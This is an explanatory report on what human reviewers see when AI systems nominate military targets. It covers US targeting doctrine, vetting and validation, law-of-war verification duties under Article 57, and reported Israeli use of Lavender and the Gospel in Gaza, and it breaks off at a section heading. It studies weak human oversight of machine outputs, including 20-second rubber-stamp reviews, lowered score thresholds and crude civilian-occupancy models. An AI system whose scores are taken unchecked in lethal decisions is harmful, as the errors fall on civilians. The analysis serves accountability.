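# What reviewers of machine-nominated targets see: source intelligence, scores and summaries

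## What is a machine-nominated target, and what can its reviewer be shown?

A machine-nominated target is a person, building or object that software has proposed for attack and that a human has not yet approved. The software is a type of AI decision-support system, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as software that uses AI tools to take in, generate, share and act on information. It does not fire the weapon. Its reviewers are the analysts, lawyers and commanders who must accept or reject each proposal.

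What a reviewer can reject depends on what counts as a target. The main manual of American targeting doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), defines a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that commanders are considering for action. NATO doctrine has a wider definition, which covers any area, structure, object, person or group against which a force can use its capabilities to create an effect. The United States has entered a formal reservation to it. Under the American definition, the reviewer checks a claim about function, for example that a building is now being used for a particular purpose by the adversary. To reject the nomination, the reviewer needs some reason to think that the building does something else, that it no longer serves that purpose, or that the software has picked out the wrong building. Those reasons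 come from evidence, so the form in which the reviewer receives it matters a good deal.

### From detection to strike

The process begins when a sensor or an analyst detects something, such as a vehicle in drone footage or a radar signal, but detection alone does not make it a target. Under the American procedure in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016), any regional command, armed service or agency may then submit it as a "target development nomination", with images and diagrams attached. Staff gather the intelligence, images and coordinates for each target in a file called a target folder. A separate quality check follows, and an incomplete file goes back to the people who sent it.

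The next step, vetting, tests whether the intelligence is accurate. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency (which intercepts communications) and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (which handles imagery and maps) normally vote. They consider nine elements, including the target's location, function, description and sourcing. Each agency votes within its own discipline and can concur, concur with comments, disagree with reasons, or abstain. The question of whether to strike is left to validation, where a legal adviser makes a recommendation and the commander, or a senior officer with delegated authority, decides whether the target serves the commander's aims and complies with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

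A validated target goes on a standing list, with or without restrictions. Staffs then pick targets from the list to hit in a given period. The doctrine also calls this step "nomination". A board ranks the picks and the commander approves the ranking. Planners match weapons to targets, estimate the harm to people nearby and assign forces. After the strike, analysts assess the damage.

A target can reach validation without any outside agency having checked the intelligence behind it, because commanders can skip vetting. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff allowed this but advised against it. In 2018 they called vetting optional and intended it for targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation or that may have both civilian and military uses, because vetting every target would overload the agencies. When an agency does vet a target, its disagreement does not bind the commander.

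The sequence also runs faster for targets that appear unexpectedly. American doctrine calls this dynamic targeting, and it usually covers the current 24-hour period. The same general standards apply, but staff may describe the target in less detail before the strike.

Newer editions have replaced both texts. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine in April 2026 which opens the way to more use of AI in designating targets. The basic order survives at least in training, where the Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026), issued in August, still covers nomination and review, vetting, validation and prioritisation.

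### New finds and old entries

Software can join this sequence at two points. A system that searches drone video or phone records may find a place that nobody had on file. Its proposal comes at the start, before any vetting, and the reviewer's main concern is whether the software has correctly identified what it detected.

Other software searches or ranks lists that people compiled earlier. Its output enters the targeting process near the end, among targets that agencies may have vetted and a commander may have validated years before. The risk is that the old human judgement no longer holds, and a ranking adds no evidence about that. For example, a building ranked first for strategic importance may have changed hands since people assessed it.

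Such lists come from a target database, a standing record of places and their assessed function. The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026) describes the American one, which the Defense Intelligence Agency maintains. Each entry has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and various agencies and commands must keep the intelligence behind each number up to date. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2016 rules, staff should vet a listed target again only if someone has observed a significant change in its function, so an unobserved change does not prompt new vetting. But each command must also set a cut-off date for the supporting intelligence, and a target whose intelligence has passed that date needs new vetting and validation before it can return to the list. The strictness of this requirement depends on the cut-off the command chooses.

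A system can change from a search tool into one that nominates targets. The American Maven Smart System began in 2017 as a way to search drone footage for possible militant hideouts. By 2026, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), commanders could use it to generate target lists by category and rank them by importance. The Independent reports more cautiously that the language model inside Maven identifies points of interest but does not explicitly create targets.

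Some software proposes targets, while other software only processes intelligence. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that proposing targets is the more dangerous use, because it lets people hand over the decision about who might die. They also concede that both kinds of software can make the same mistakes. This matters to a reviewer because a phone call mistranslated by software can end up in a folder that a human analyst wrote and a human officer nominated, and nothing about the nomination would suggest that a machine had a part in it.

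### What the sources are

Source intelligence is the original material, before anyone has condensed it. It comes in a handful of kinds, each good for different things.

Imagery comes from satellites, aircraft and drones. A still picture shows what was in a place at one moment, and drone video can show who comes and goes, but neither directly shows what people intend.

Signals intelligence includes the content of intercepted calls, emails and radio traffic, metadata (who contacted whom, when and from where), and emissions from equipment such as radars. Content can reveal a purpose if the listener understands the language and the context, while metadata shows a pattern of contact but not the reason for it.

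Human intelligence comes from informants, agents and prisoners. They can describe the inside of a building, which a satellite cannot photograph, but the value of what they say depends on how they learned it and whether they are honest.

Open-source intelligence is public material such as social-media posts, broadcasts and business records. Armed forces also use thermal, acoustic and seismic sensors, which detect heat, sound and ground vibration.

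Most nominations combine several of these. Together they are stronger evidence than any single item only if the items are independent. An informant who repeats a rumour from social media, for example, has not confirmed it. A reviewer can judge whether the items are independent only by knowing where each one came from.

### One building in six forms

In an invented example, four pieces of intelligence concern a brick cold store in a port town. A satellite image from March 2021 shows army trucks at the loading bay. In a phone call from June 2024, a man tells a driver to take "the parts" to the cold store. In August 2024 an informant reports that a militia keeps drone engines there. The informant heard this from a cousin, and the handler has marked the informant as untested. A satellite image from November 2025 shows refrigerated vans and market stalls outside.

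**Source intelligence.** A reviewer who opens all four items sees four dates, a warning about the informant and a recent picture that fits badly with a weapons store. The reviewer may also think of possibilities that nobody wrote down, for example that the town might have two cold stores or that "the parts" might be for a compressor. But the material contains only what someone collected, and nobody has photographed the inside.

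**Target folder.** An analyst assembles the folder to support a nomination, and it is laid out for that purpose. The standard summary that the Joint Chiefs of Staff prescribed in 2016 has eight headings: the target's significance, its description, its function, the expected effect of a strike, its critical elements, concerns about collateral damage, concerns about losing a source of intelligence, and source documentation. None of the eight is for contrary evidence or rival explanations. An agency that disagrees must give its reasons with its vote. An open section at the end has room for the vans and stalls, but the November image is included only if somebody decides that it belongs. The informant may appear only as a serial number in the list of sources. The folder has a production date and a date of last update, and an analyst who judges it still valid adds the word "revalidated" with a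 new date. The cold store's folder could therefore have a date from 2026 on the front while its only picture of army trucks is from 2021. A careful reviewer can still notice this, since each image should have its own date.

**Database entry.** In American practice the folder and the database overlap, because much of the folder's text is stored in the database as remarks. The core of an entry is only a name, a number, coordinates, a country and a code for the function. For the cold store, the code might stand for military storage. The informant's poor grade and the reasoning behind the code are recorded elsewhere. A site with two functions gets a separate facility entry for each, so a reviewer who opens only the military one may never learn about the fish market.

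**Summary.** A person or a language model might condense the material to: "Militia depot for drone parts, in use since 2021, reported by several sources." Each phrase has some basis, but "since 2021" implies continuous use when the evidence is one image and two much later reports. "Several sources" omits that one account is second-hand, and the vans aren't mentioned at all. Information can also be lost before the summary is written. Wood and colleagues describe a product from the company Primer that, according to its marketing, strips music and non-Russian speech from intercepted audio, translates the rest and reduces it to bullet points. They warn that software poorly trained in a local dialect may flag a harmless expression as suspect. If that happens to "the parts", the innocent reading is lost before anyone starts to summarise.

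**Label.** The screen shows only the words "militia depot", with no date, source or sign of doubt. It would show the same words even if a drone had filmed rockets being carried into the building yesterday. Reviewers can object only based on something they already know from elsewhere.

**Score.** The screen shows 0.87, and without a label the reviewer cannot tell what the number refers to. Wood and colleagues report that the Israeli system Lavender combines such things as phone metadata, social-media connections and frequent changes of address into a person's score. A score is better than a bare label in that it comes in degrees and may take contrary evidence into account. But the reviewer cannot tell from the number whether it did, and would see the same 0.87 if the vans had lowered the cold store's score from 0.95 or if the model had never received the November image.

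These losses are typical but not inevitable. A summary can give all four dates, and a score can come with links to everything behind it. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), a design for the Brazilian armed forces, requires every recommendation to have a justification traceable to the data the software consulted, so that a human can validate or reject the recommendation. How useful a link is depends on what the reviewer sees after clicking it.

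### Existing, open and usable

Saying that a reviewer "has access to the intelligence" can mean that the material exists, that the reviewer is allowed to open it, or that the reviewer has the time and skill to use it. An official can truthfully claim one of these even if the others are false.

Material can be missing because nobody collected it or nobody kept it. The voting rules of the Joint Chiefs of Staff deal with this fairly well. An agency that has no intelligence for checking the target must abstain and give that as its reason. If an agency does not answer, the staff may not count its silence as an abstention and must tell the officer who validates the target that the agency did not vote. A reviewer who sees the abstentions, the reasons for them and any missing votes can tell how much checking took place, which is not possible from the words "no objections" alone.

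A reviewer may not be permitted to see all the intelligence behind a nomination. Someone with clearance for imagery may have none for an informant's report, and an allied service may share the gist of a phone call but not the recording. When several organisations produce target folders together, the Joint Chiefs of Staff assume for planning purposes that the commander will authorise access to relevant information, that the organisations will have working connections with each other, and that there will be enough trained staff. If any of these assumptions is wrong, an analyst may have to build the folder from whatever information is available.

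Reviewers need both skills and time to use source intelligence. The cold-store call is worth little to a reviewer who does not speak the language, and a satellite image takes training to read. The agencies have ten working days to vet a routine batch of about 20 targets, or half a working day per target for a team that does nothing else. For urgent requests, the limit is 48 hours.

Armed forces have long had too few analysts to read all the intelligence they collect, and this is one of the better arguments for using software. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left "a lot of information on the floor" because it had too few analysts. He favours AI in target selection for this reason. Software might find a picture of market stalls that would otherwise protect nobody because it sat unseen in an archive. But an armed force can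 also use the gain in speed to cut staff. CSET reports that an American army corps using Maven did targeting work with a team of 20 that had needed 2,000 people in 2003. If the amount of work is the same, each member of the smaller team is responsible for a hundred times as much of it. A reviewer on such a team may be allowed to play the June 2024 call but never have time to do so.

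## What do military rules and the law of war require a reviewer to check?

American targeting rules make the analysts who build a target folder and the agencies that vet it responsible for most source checking, and require much less from the officer who approves the target. The law of war imposes a broader duty on everyone who plans or decides on an attack, but lawyers disagree about whether an officer can meet that duty by trusting what staff or software has prepared.

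### What the folder must contain

Under the 2016 instruction from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, analysts build a target folder in three stages. In the basic stage, they record the target's identity, location and function. In the intermediate stage, they complete the standard summary, including the list of sources, and the folder then has enough for vetting. The advanced stage covers aimpoints, weapons and the estimate of harm to people nearby, and it normally follows validation. The evidence that the target matches its description in the nomination should therefore be in the folder by the end of the intermediate stage.

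The instruction's sample folders list each source report's serial number, originator and date. Material without a serial number, such as drone video, must go into the folder itself, so that the record keeps all the intelligence used and the vetting agencies can review it thoroughly. This includes drone video in which software finds a target.

The instruction is less clear about the software's own output. It defines source materials as intelligence reports, imagery and finished intelligence products, and a score is none of these. A unit could probably omit the score without breaking the rule as written, and the reviewer would then have no way of knowing that a model had proposed the target.

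The rules on recording doubt are weaker. If an analyst enters a statement in the target database without choosing a confidence level, the system fills in "Truth Cannot Be Judged". This default is cautious, but a reviewer who sees it cannot tell whether the analyst weighed the evidence or skipped the box. Analysts can also note intelligence gaps, meaning what they do not know about the target, but a target can go through vetting without such a note.

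One of the sample folders, about an invented shipping company that smuggles arms, shows how a warning can get lost. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency agrees with the description of the company but comments that an area marked "unidentified" on a 2008 graphic is a recreation area, and that the folder should list it as a collateral damage concern. The folder's collateral damage entry nevertheless states that the agencies submitted no such concerns. The command is responsible for copying agency comments into the folder but, presumably by accident, has not copied this one. A reviewer who read only the collateral damage entry would not learn about the recreation area.

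### What vetting and validation leave unchecked

Each agency votes only within its own discipline, so its agreement does not certify anyone else's evidence or the software. In 2018 the Joint Chiefs of Staff added that vetting responses are meant to clarify the risk and uncertainty of a target, not to share the risk of the strike. The commander is therefore equally responsible for the strike whether all four agencies agreed or none was consulted.

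Officers validate a target twice, first for planning and later, when an operation is near, for engagement. In the second validation, they consider conditions that change, such as the rules of engagement and the likely harm to civilians. When officers validate a target for planning, staff must record its identifier, the forum, the date, the command, the person who validated it and the list it joined. They don't have to record what that person looked at, so the entry may not show whether the officer read every intercept or one line of text.

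Apart from the commander's general freedom to skip vetting, the 2016 instruction exempted military units, personnel and equipment that by their nature clearly perform a military function. This exemption is sensible for a column of tanks but riskier when software supplies the description, because a model that mislabels a lorry as a rocket launcher also puts it in a class of targets that needs no vetting. In a crisis, forces may also strike targets that staff have neither developed to the usual standard nor vetted. Under the instruction, they are to consult a standing list of sensitive entities first, but that list is meant to protect friendly assets.

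Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge "Due Diligence" in Targeting the Enemy*, noted that the Joint Chiefs' instruction warns in bold type that staff could damage American and allied strategy if they fail to develop targets with due diligence. But the 2018 doctrine lets commanders depart from its guidance when they judge that exceptional circumstances require it.

### Do the sourcing standards reach a score?

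Two 2015 directives from the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies, set standards for written analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods. They must also explain how uncertain their judgements are, separate evidence from assumption and consider alternative explanations. Directive 206 requires analytic products to cite their sources, so that a reader can trace a claim to the report behind it. The Joint Chiefs' 2016 instruction applies Directive 206 to the sources in a target folder.

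An analyst who followed these standards would avoid most of the faults in the summary of the invented cold store. The analyst would have to cite each source, disclose the informant's poor grade, present "in use since 2021" as an inference and discuss whether the building had become a fish market.

Neither directive has rules written for language models or target scores, so whether they apply depends on how the output is used. If an agency issues a machine-generated summary as an analytic product, the standards should apply, because they cover analytic products regardless of who or what drafted them. If the summary appears only in a command's targeting software and no agency issues it, there is a good argument that the directives do not cover it, though the command could still choose to follow them.

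Directive 203 is harder to apply to a score. When an analyst cites one in a report, the directive's requirement to describe data and methods would seem to oblige the analyst to explain what the model measured and how reliable it is. A score of 0.87 shown alone on a screen lacks that explanation. On the directive's scale for matching words to probabilities, 0.87 falls under "very likely" (80 to 95 per cent). But the directive separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement, which depends on the quality of the evidence. One old photograph and twenty recent ones might produce the same score, and a reviewer who translated it into "very likely" would have what looks like an analytic judgement without the reasons the directive requires.

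### Article 57 and the reasonable commander

The main legal duty to check a target comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its objective is military and not civilian, and must cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not military. They must also take constant care to spare civilians throughout the operation, so their duty continues after someone approves the target.

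The United States has not joined the protocol, but *When Intelligence Fails*, a Just Security legal analysis of an American strike in 2026, treats Article 57 as customary law that binds the country anyway. States commonly understand "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military and humanitarian considerations. A platoon under fire can do less checking than a headquarters planning a strike for next week.

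They must verify the target's current status. Under Article 52 of the protocol, an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and attacking it offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". If the attacker doubts whether a school or other place normally used for civilian purposes is contributing to military action, the attacker must presume that it is not. A target database entry that was accurate when an analyst wrote it can still fail this test years later. Just Security therefore argues that doing everything feasible to verify a target includes, at the least, using reasonably current data. It finds years-old data especially hard to defend for a fixed site that the attacker can observe freely.

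The treaty sets no percentage for how sure an attacker must be. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the 'Lavender' in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, explains why this matters for facial recognition, which the Israeli military has reportedly used in Gaza. The software produces only a probability that two images show the same person, and someone has to choose how high that probability must be before the system reports a match. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more real ones. A reviewer who sees only the word "match" does not know what the threshold was or why someone chose it.

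Courts and military lawyers judge such decisions by the standard of a reasonable commander. They consider what the commander could have known before the attack, so later discoveries do not count against a careful decision. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia gave a well-known version of this test in its 2003 *Galić* judgment, asking whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making "reasonable use of the information available", would have expected excessive civilian casualties. Lawyers apply similar reasoning to the identification of targets.

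The tribunal's wording requires commanders to make reasonable use of the available information, which suggests that "available" includes information they could readily have obtained. In this sense, an image behind a working link is available even if nobody opens it. If the word covered only the information in front of the commander, an officer who read a short summary would be legally safer than one who saw more.

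According to Just Security, the United States considers the duty to distinguish civilian from military objects met if the attacker reasonably and honestly believed that the target was lawful. Just Security itself holds that the target must actually be military, and that a sincere but negligent belief does not make a strike lawful. Under either view, it matters what the reviewer did to form the belief.

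### May a commander rely on processed intelligence?

One view is that commanders may act on intelligence that a trusted staff has processed for them. A general cannot translate every intercept or interpret every satellite image, and specialists would do both better, so military staffs divide the work by skill. Article 57 allows this because it requires verification but does not require each person in the chain to repeat it.

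A committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor gave this view some support in 2000, when it reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing campaign. It described the duty to verify as high but not absolute and left commanders some discretion over which resources to use. It also advised against charging senior leaders over the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, because another agency had given them wrong information. But the committee was discussing criminal charges, which require more than a breach of Article 57, and it held that commanders must set up an effective system for collecting and evaluating intelligence about targets, so a commander cannot rely on just any staff.

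The opposing view is that a reviewer who approves an output without being able to examine it has not verified it. Just Security argues that the duty to verify cannot pass to an algorithm and that a human must remain accountable at the point of approval. It also extends the duty to targeting officers, lawyers and the commanders in the approval chain, even when an intelligence agency supplied the classification. A legal review adds little if it starts from the same mistaken classification, because the lawyer will correctly conclude that a naval facility is a lawful target without finding out whether the building is a naval facility.

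The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) extends the duty to the people who set up the software. In it Marta Bo, who studies international law and military technology, notes that planners can choose which datasets such a system uses and can have it flag old data and prompt further checks. She argues that planners who don't do this have already failed to take a feasible precaution, and that failing to compare the output with other intelligence is a further fault. Andersin is less categorical, concluding that commanders need a better technical understanding of these systems and enough time to check their recommendations.

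### The reviewer who could have looked

As a test, suppose a reviewer assessing the cold store sees the label "militia depot" and a score of 0.87. The reviewer has a working link to all four pieces of intelligence, clearance to view them, and an hour to decide. The reviewer approves the target without clicking the link, and so never sees the vans and market stalls in the November 2025 image.

If a competent analyst examined the four items that morning and confirmed the target, someone who thinks reviewers may rely on their staff can defend the reviewer, because the check took place and the reviewer had reason to trust the analyst. The defence is weaker if the analyst's approval was two years old, or if the reviewer ignored a sign of doubt on the screen.

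If no person has examined the sources, the reviewer has no human check to rely on. A system's test record supports trusting it only if the new case resembles the test cases and the system has received current information. When both conditions hold, a well-tested system may deserve as much trust as an analyst, since software may make fewer mistakes than a tired person. This reviewer neither opened the link nor asked anyone, and so could not know whether the model had taken the November image into account, although with an hour to spare it was feasible to find out.

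On the view that an unexamined output does not count as verification, the reviewer fails more simply, by not examining the output. The breach would be the same even if the cold store turned out to be full of drone engines, because Article 57 governs what people do before the attack. If this view is applied strictly, however, the commander whose analyst checked everything that morning would also be in breach. The view can also overstate the value of opening a file, which verifies nothing if the reviewer lacks the skill to judge its contents.

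A more moderate version would require that someone able to judge the evidence has examined it or obtained new evidence, such as a fresh drone image, and that the person who approves the strike has good reason to believe this was done. This version fits the wording of Article 57 better than either extreme. It would excuse the commander with the careful analyst and fault the reviewer who had an hour to check a score but trusted it unchecked. People would still disagree about cases where the software has an excellent test record and there is no time for a human check.

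If building the link was practicable, an armed force could not avoid the problem by leaving it out. Its absence might excuse the individual reviewer, who cannot open what the screen does not offer, but it would not excuse the people who designed the process. They too planned the attack, and they and their commanders have the duty to run an effective intelligence system.

### What follows from a failure to check

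Just Security treats a failure to verify a target as a violation of the law of war, separate from the violation of attacking a civilian object. Such a failure is not necessarily a crime. In the Iranian town of Minab, a strike killed more than 160 people at a school, and a preliminary American inquiry traced the strike to outdated target data. Just Security and Bo disagree about how close the failure to verify in that case came to being a crime.

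According to Just Security, a war crime of this kind requires intent and knowledge, and even gross negligence is not enough, so a prosecution is unlikely if nobody in the chain knew that the building was a school. Bo agrees that a failure to take precautions is not itself a war crime, but argues that a gross failure can be evidence of intent, knowledge or recklessness. She considers this failure so obvious that it would be hard to argue that the targeting staff did not at least consciously accept the risk. Her conclusion goes further than the known facts allow. An unopened file shows that a reviewer did not look, but a prosecutor would need evidence that the reviewer knew of a risk, such as a warning that the data was old, to show that the reviewer accepted it.

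Just Security describes prosecution for dereliction of duty under American military law as a more realistic route. A prosecutor would have to show that a service member had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and willfully or negligently failed to perform it. For the cold-store reviewer, much would depend on whether an order or local procedure required someone in that post to open the sources. If the unit had never assigned that task, it would be hard to convict a particular person of neglecting it.

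Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, argues that wartime accidents fall into a legal gap. Individuals are criminally liable only if they acted wilfully, and the state is responsible only if it committed a wrongful act. The gap is narrower if Just Security is right that failing to verify is a violation, because a state could then be responsible for a strike it honestly calls a mistake. But Crootof points out that even a finding against the state does not guarantee compensation for the people harmed.

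### Does the policy on autonomous weapons apply?

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known policy on AI in war, gives little guidance to reviewers of machine-nominated targets. Its January 2023 edition covers autonomous weapon systems, which can select and engage targets without further human action once activated, and semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Both must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Stand-alone software that nominates buildings as targets is not a weapon system, so the 2023 edition does not cover it.

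The boundary is somewhat artificial. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes one that identifies possible targets and presents them to an operator, so the policy covers proposing a target when a weapon's own computer does it but not when a separate program does. Covering separate programs would not help the reviewer much anyway. The directive requires that trained operators can understand the system's controls and status, but not that they can see the intelligence behind a target.

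Other policies came closer to the problem because they dealt with civilian harm whatever the technology involved. Crootof describes the Pentagon's 2022 action plan, which instructed the department to use AI tools to reduce risk to civilians, and the formal policy that followed. The department hired about 166 people to carry out the work. Crootof also cites research into more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of the cases of civilian harm in Afghanistan. She writes that the department scrapped the policies and eliminated the positions under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth.

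## What did Israeli reviewers see when the machine named a target in Gaza?

Much of the public evidence about how people review machine-nominated targets concerns two Israeli systems used in the war in Gaza that began in October 2023. Lavender scored people by how likely they were to be militants, and the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposed buildings and other places as targets. Intelligence officers have told journalists, almost always anonymously, that analysts could open at least some of the source intelligence behind a nomination, but that early in the war some units did not require this and left little time for it. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) say their rules require an analyst to examine each target independently.

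### How the war changed the checking

Before the war, Israeli intelligence kept a "target bank", a list of precise coordinates for tunnels, other military sites and individual militants. According to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, which the NZ Herald republished, analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target.

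*‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian news site +972 Magazine, quotes the former chief of staff Aviv Kochavi on how much software sped up the creation of targets. He said the army used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza, but in the 2021 war its new AI-based target centre generated 100 a day.

After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, the air force used up much of the target bank within days. *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), a New York Times investigation based on more than 100 interviews with soldiers and officials, reports that an order on the first day allowed mid-ranking officers to strike the lowest-ranking fighters as well as commanders. Intelligence units therefore had tens of thousands of people to find. Five officers said that superiors encouraged many of these units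 to propose a certain number of targets each day. Elite units looking for senior leaders got more time, but most other units, especially those attached to infantry divisions, got very little, so junior suspects were likely to receive the least careful review.

### Lavender: a name, a score and a voice

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), published in +972 Magazine, gave the first public description of the system, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. Lavender processed surveillance data on most of Gaza's population and rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Three people told the Washington Post that a person's score could rise if they were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, frequently changed phone number or address, or were named in Hamas files. Many people who are not militants share a group with one or move often, particularly where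 war has repeatedly driven families from their homes.

One of Abraham's sources said that the number of people marked as suspected militants kept changing with the minimum score the army set for that label. At its peak, the number was about 37,000. These people were already marked when officers reviewed them, so the officers seem to have received the score mainly in the form of the label.

According to Abraham, the army did not require those officers to find out why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the raw intelligence. For suspected junior militants, the only check was that the target was a man. The armed groups have no women in their military wings, so officers assumed a female target was a mistake. An officer whom Abraham calls B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and did dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

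B. checked by listening to a recording of someone speaking, because it does not take long to tell a man's voice from a woman's. The recording was source intelligence, but he used it only to establish the speaker's sex. In a passage that Common Dreams reproduced, he explained that a suspect might have given his phone to "his son, his older brother, or just a random man", whom the army would then bomb at home with his family. He said this happened often and accounted for most of Lavender's mistakes. All three would pass a check for a male voice. To reject them, B. would have needed a sample of the wanted man's voice to compare, or enough time to work out from the conversation who was speaking.

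The 20-second figure is one officer's account of his own work. The Washington Post reported that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel took from three minutes to five hours, and that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the early target operation. Two people told the newspaper that the army had previously required two pieces of "human-derived intelligence" to confirm a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops in the Gaza division attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the army required only corroboration that the target was male.

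Kingsley likewise found that practice differed between units. Some officers would confirm a person as a militant only after hearing him talk about his part in Hamas's military wing, so they could reject a man whose calls were all about work and family. In other units, three officers said, it was enough that Lavender listed him. The listing that had brought the man to the officer's attention then also served as the confirmation.

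Approving a person as a target did not by itself authorise a strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* points out that B. himself called the permission to bomb "subject to an examination of collateral damage". That examination could stop a strike if too many other people were in the house, but it did not include a second check of whether the man was a militant.

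### Where the figure of 90 per cent came from

Lavender began the war as an auxiliary tool. About two weeks in, according to Abraham, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and found that it had identified their affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90 per cent of cases. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists, although that result implied that about one person in ten on them was not a militant. The sample in effect replaced individual checks, since officers who knew that the system was usually right had less reason to check each case.

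The check could measure only how often reviewers agreed with the machine's classifications, although a random sample is a reasonable way to estimate how often a list is wrong. If the reviewers relied on the same outdated phone record as the machine, they would confirm its mistake. The result also depended on what they meant by a Hamas operative. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the team used the term loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Reviewers who shared that definition would have counted a civil defence worker as correctly identified.

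The figure also applied to only one version of the list. When the army lowered the threshold to mark more people, it would normally have let in weaker cases, and only a new sample could have shown how many. Such a sample would not show the errors that B. described, where the wanted man might belong to Hamas, as the list said, but his brother was answering the phone.

According to the Washington Post, the army used facial recognition to locate people whom Lavender had flagged, comparing live photographs of people in their homes with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. A soldier said the matches seemed accurate, but some of his colleagues worried that nobody was confirming that the people were still active members, which a correct match would not show.

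The 90 per cent figure comes from Abraham's unnamed sources, and Fortune (2024) noted that it could not verify their accounts. An internal Israeli intelligence database could in principle help to test the figure. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* described the database in August 2025. It lists 47,653 people whom military intelligence considered active in the armed wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad and, according to the magazine's sources, is based on documents the army acquired from the groups. Someone with both the database and Lavender's list could count how many of the people Lavender marked also appear in the database. The proportion of civilians among the dead, which gave the article its headline, would not test the figure, because it includes everyone killed near a correctly identified target.

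### What an analyst could open in the Gospel

The Gospel combines estimates from hundreds of algorithms that search intercepted communications, satellite images and social media. One of them searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. A former officer told the Washington Post that such tools cut a week of work to 30 minutes. An analyst can check this kind of nomination fairly easily by opening the photograph and looking for fabric on the ground, but has nothing comparable to look at when checking a person's score.

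The Washington Post reported that an analyst could double-click on a prediction to see the information that had led to it.

Reviewers may not have had time to use this information. A source who had worked in the target centre told +972 Magazine that its staff prepared targets automatically from a checklist, had "no time to delve deep into the target" and believed their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced. A former intelligence officer said that a person would go over the targets before each attack but "need not spend a lot of time on them". RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, concludes that the army used its AI tools more for speed than for accuracy.

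Senior commanders saw less than the analysts. The intelligence reports they received did not indicate whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," a former senior official told the Washington Post, adding that even the person who wrote the report might not have known the difference. Commanders who did not know that software had produced a finding had no particular reason to ask how well the software had been tested. They also could not tell whether two findings that seemed to support each other came from two algorithms processing the same intercept.

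### How many civilians were in the building?

Five sources told +972 Magazine that a target file for a private home included the number of civilians an attack might kill, under the heading "collateral damage". One said that when the general directive was "Collateral Damage 5", officers could act on every file with a figure of five or less. The figure therefore mattered as much as the evidence about the target, and in many cases it too came from a model.

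Kingsley describes the model from interviews with 17 soldiers and officials. The military divided Gaza into 620 sectors, most of them a few city blocks, and used signals from phone towers to estimate how many phones were working in each. It compared phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels to estimate what share of the residents remained. Officers then typically assumed that a building had emptied at the same rate as its sector.

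Suppose 40 people lived in an apartment block before the war, and phone use in that sector has since fallen by three quarters. The model would put 10 people in the block. If two displaced families totaling 20 people had moved in, the real number would be 30, but the officer would still see 10. Phones run out of power and networks fail, so the model could also miss people who had never left. Three officers told Kingsley that the model ignored how people crowd together in wartime.

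The Washington Post reported on a display that showed even less. A soldier said his unit had to assess a bombing campaign against about 50 buildings in northern Gaza by dividing the number of people in a district, estimated from phones, by the number thought to live there. A traffic-light display turned green when occupancy was 25 per cent or less, and the building could then go to a commander for a decision. The soldier objected that the method ignored phones that were switched off and children who had none, but a commander who saw only the green light would not have known about this objection.

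Some reviewers could see far more. In the most rigorous cases Kingsley describes, officers hacked a target's phone and listened to the conversations around him, or traced the phones of the building's other residents, which could take more than an hour. Seven officials and soldiers said there was often no time for this when the target was low-ranking. The estimate could also be out of date by the time of the strike. In November 2023 the air force tried to kill a money changer seven hours after intelligence officers had last checked his location. He had left, and the strike killed two women.

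From that month, senior American special operations officers repeatedly warned their Israeli counterparts that the model was inaccurate. Israeli air force analysts urged colleagues to use drones more to look for civilians. Eleven officers said that when the military reviewed its strikes, it rarely tried to count the civilians killed, which made it almost impossible to learn how often the estimates were wrong.

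### Intercepts read through a language model

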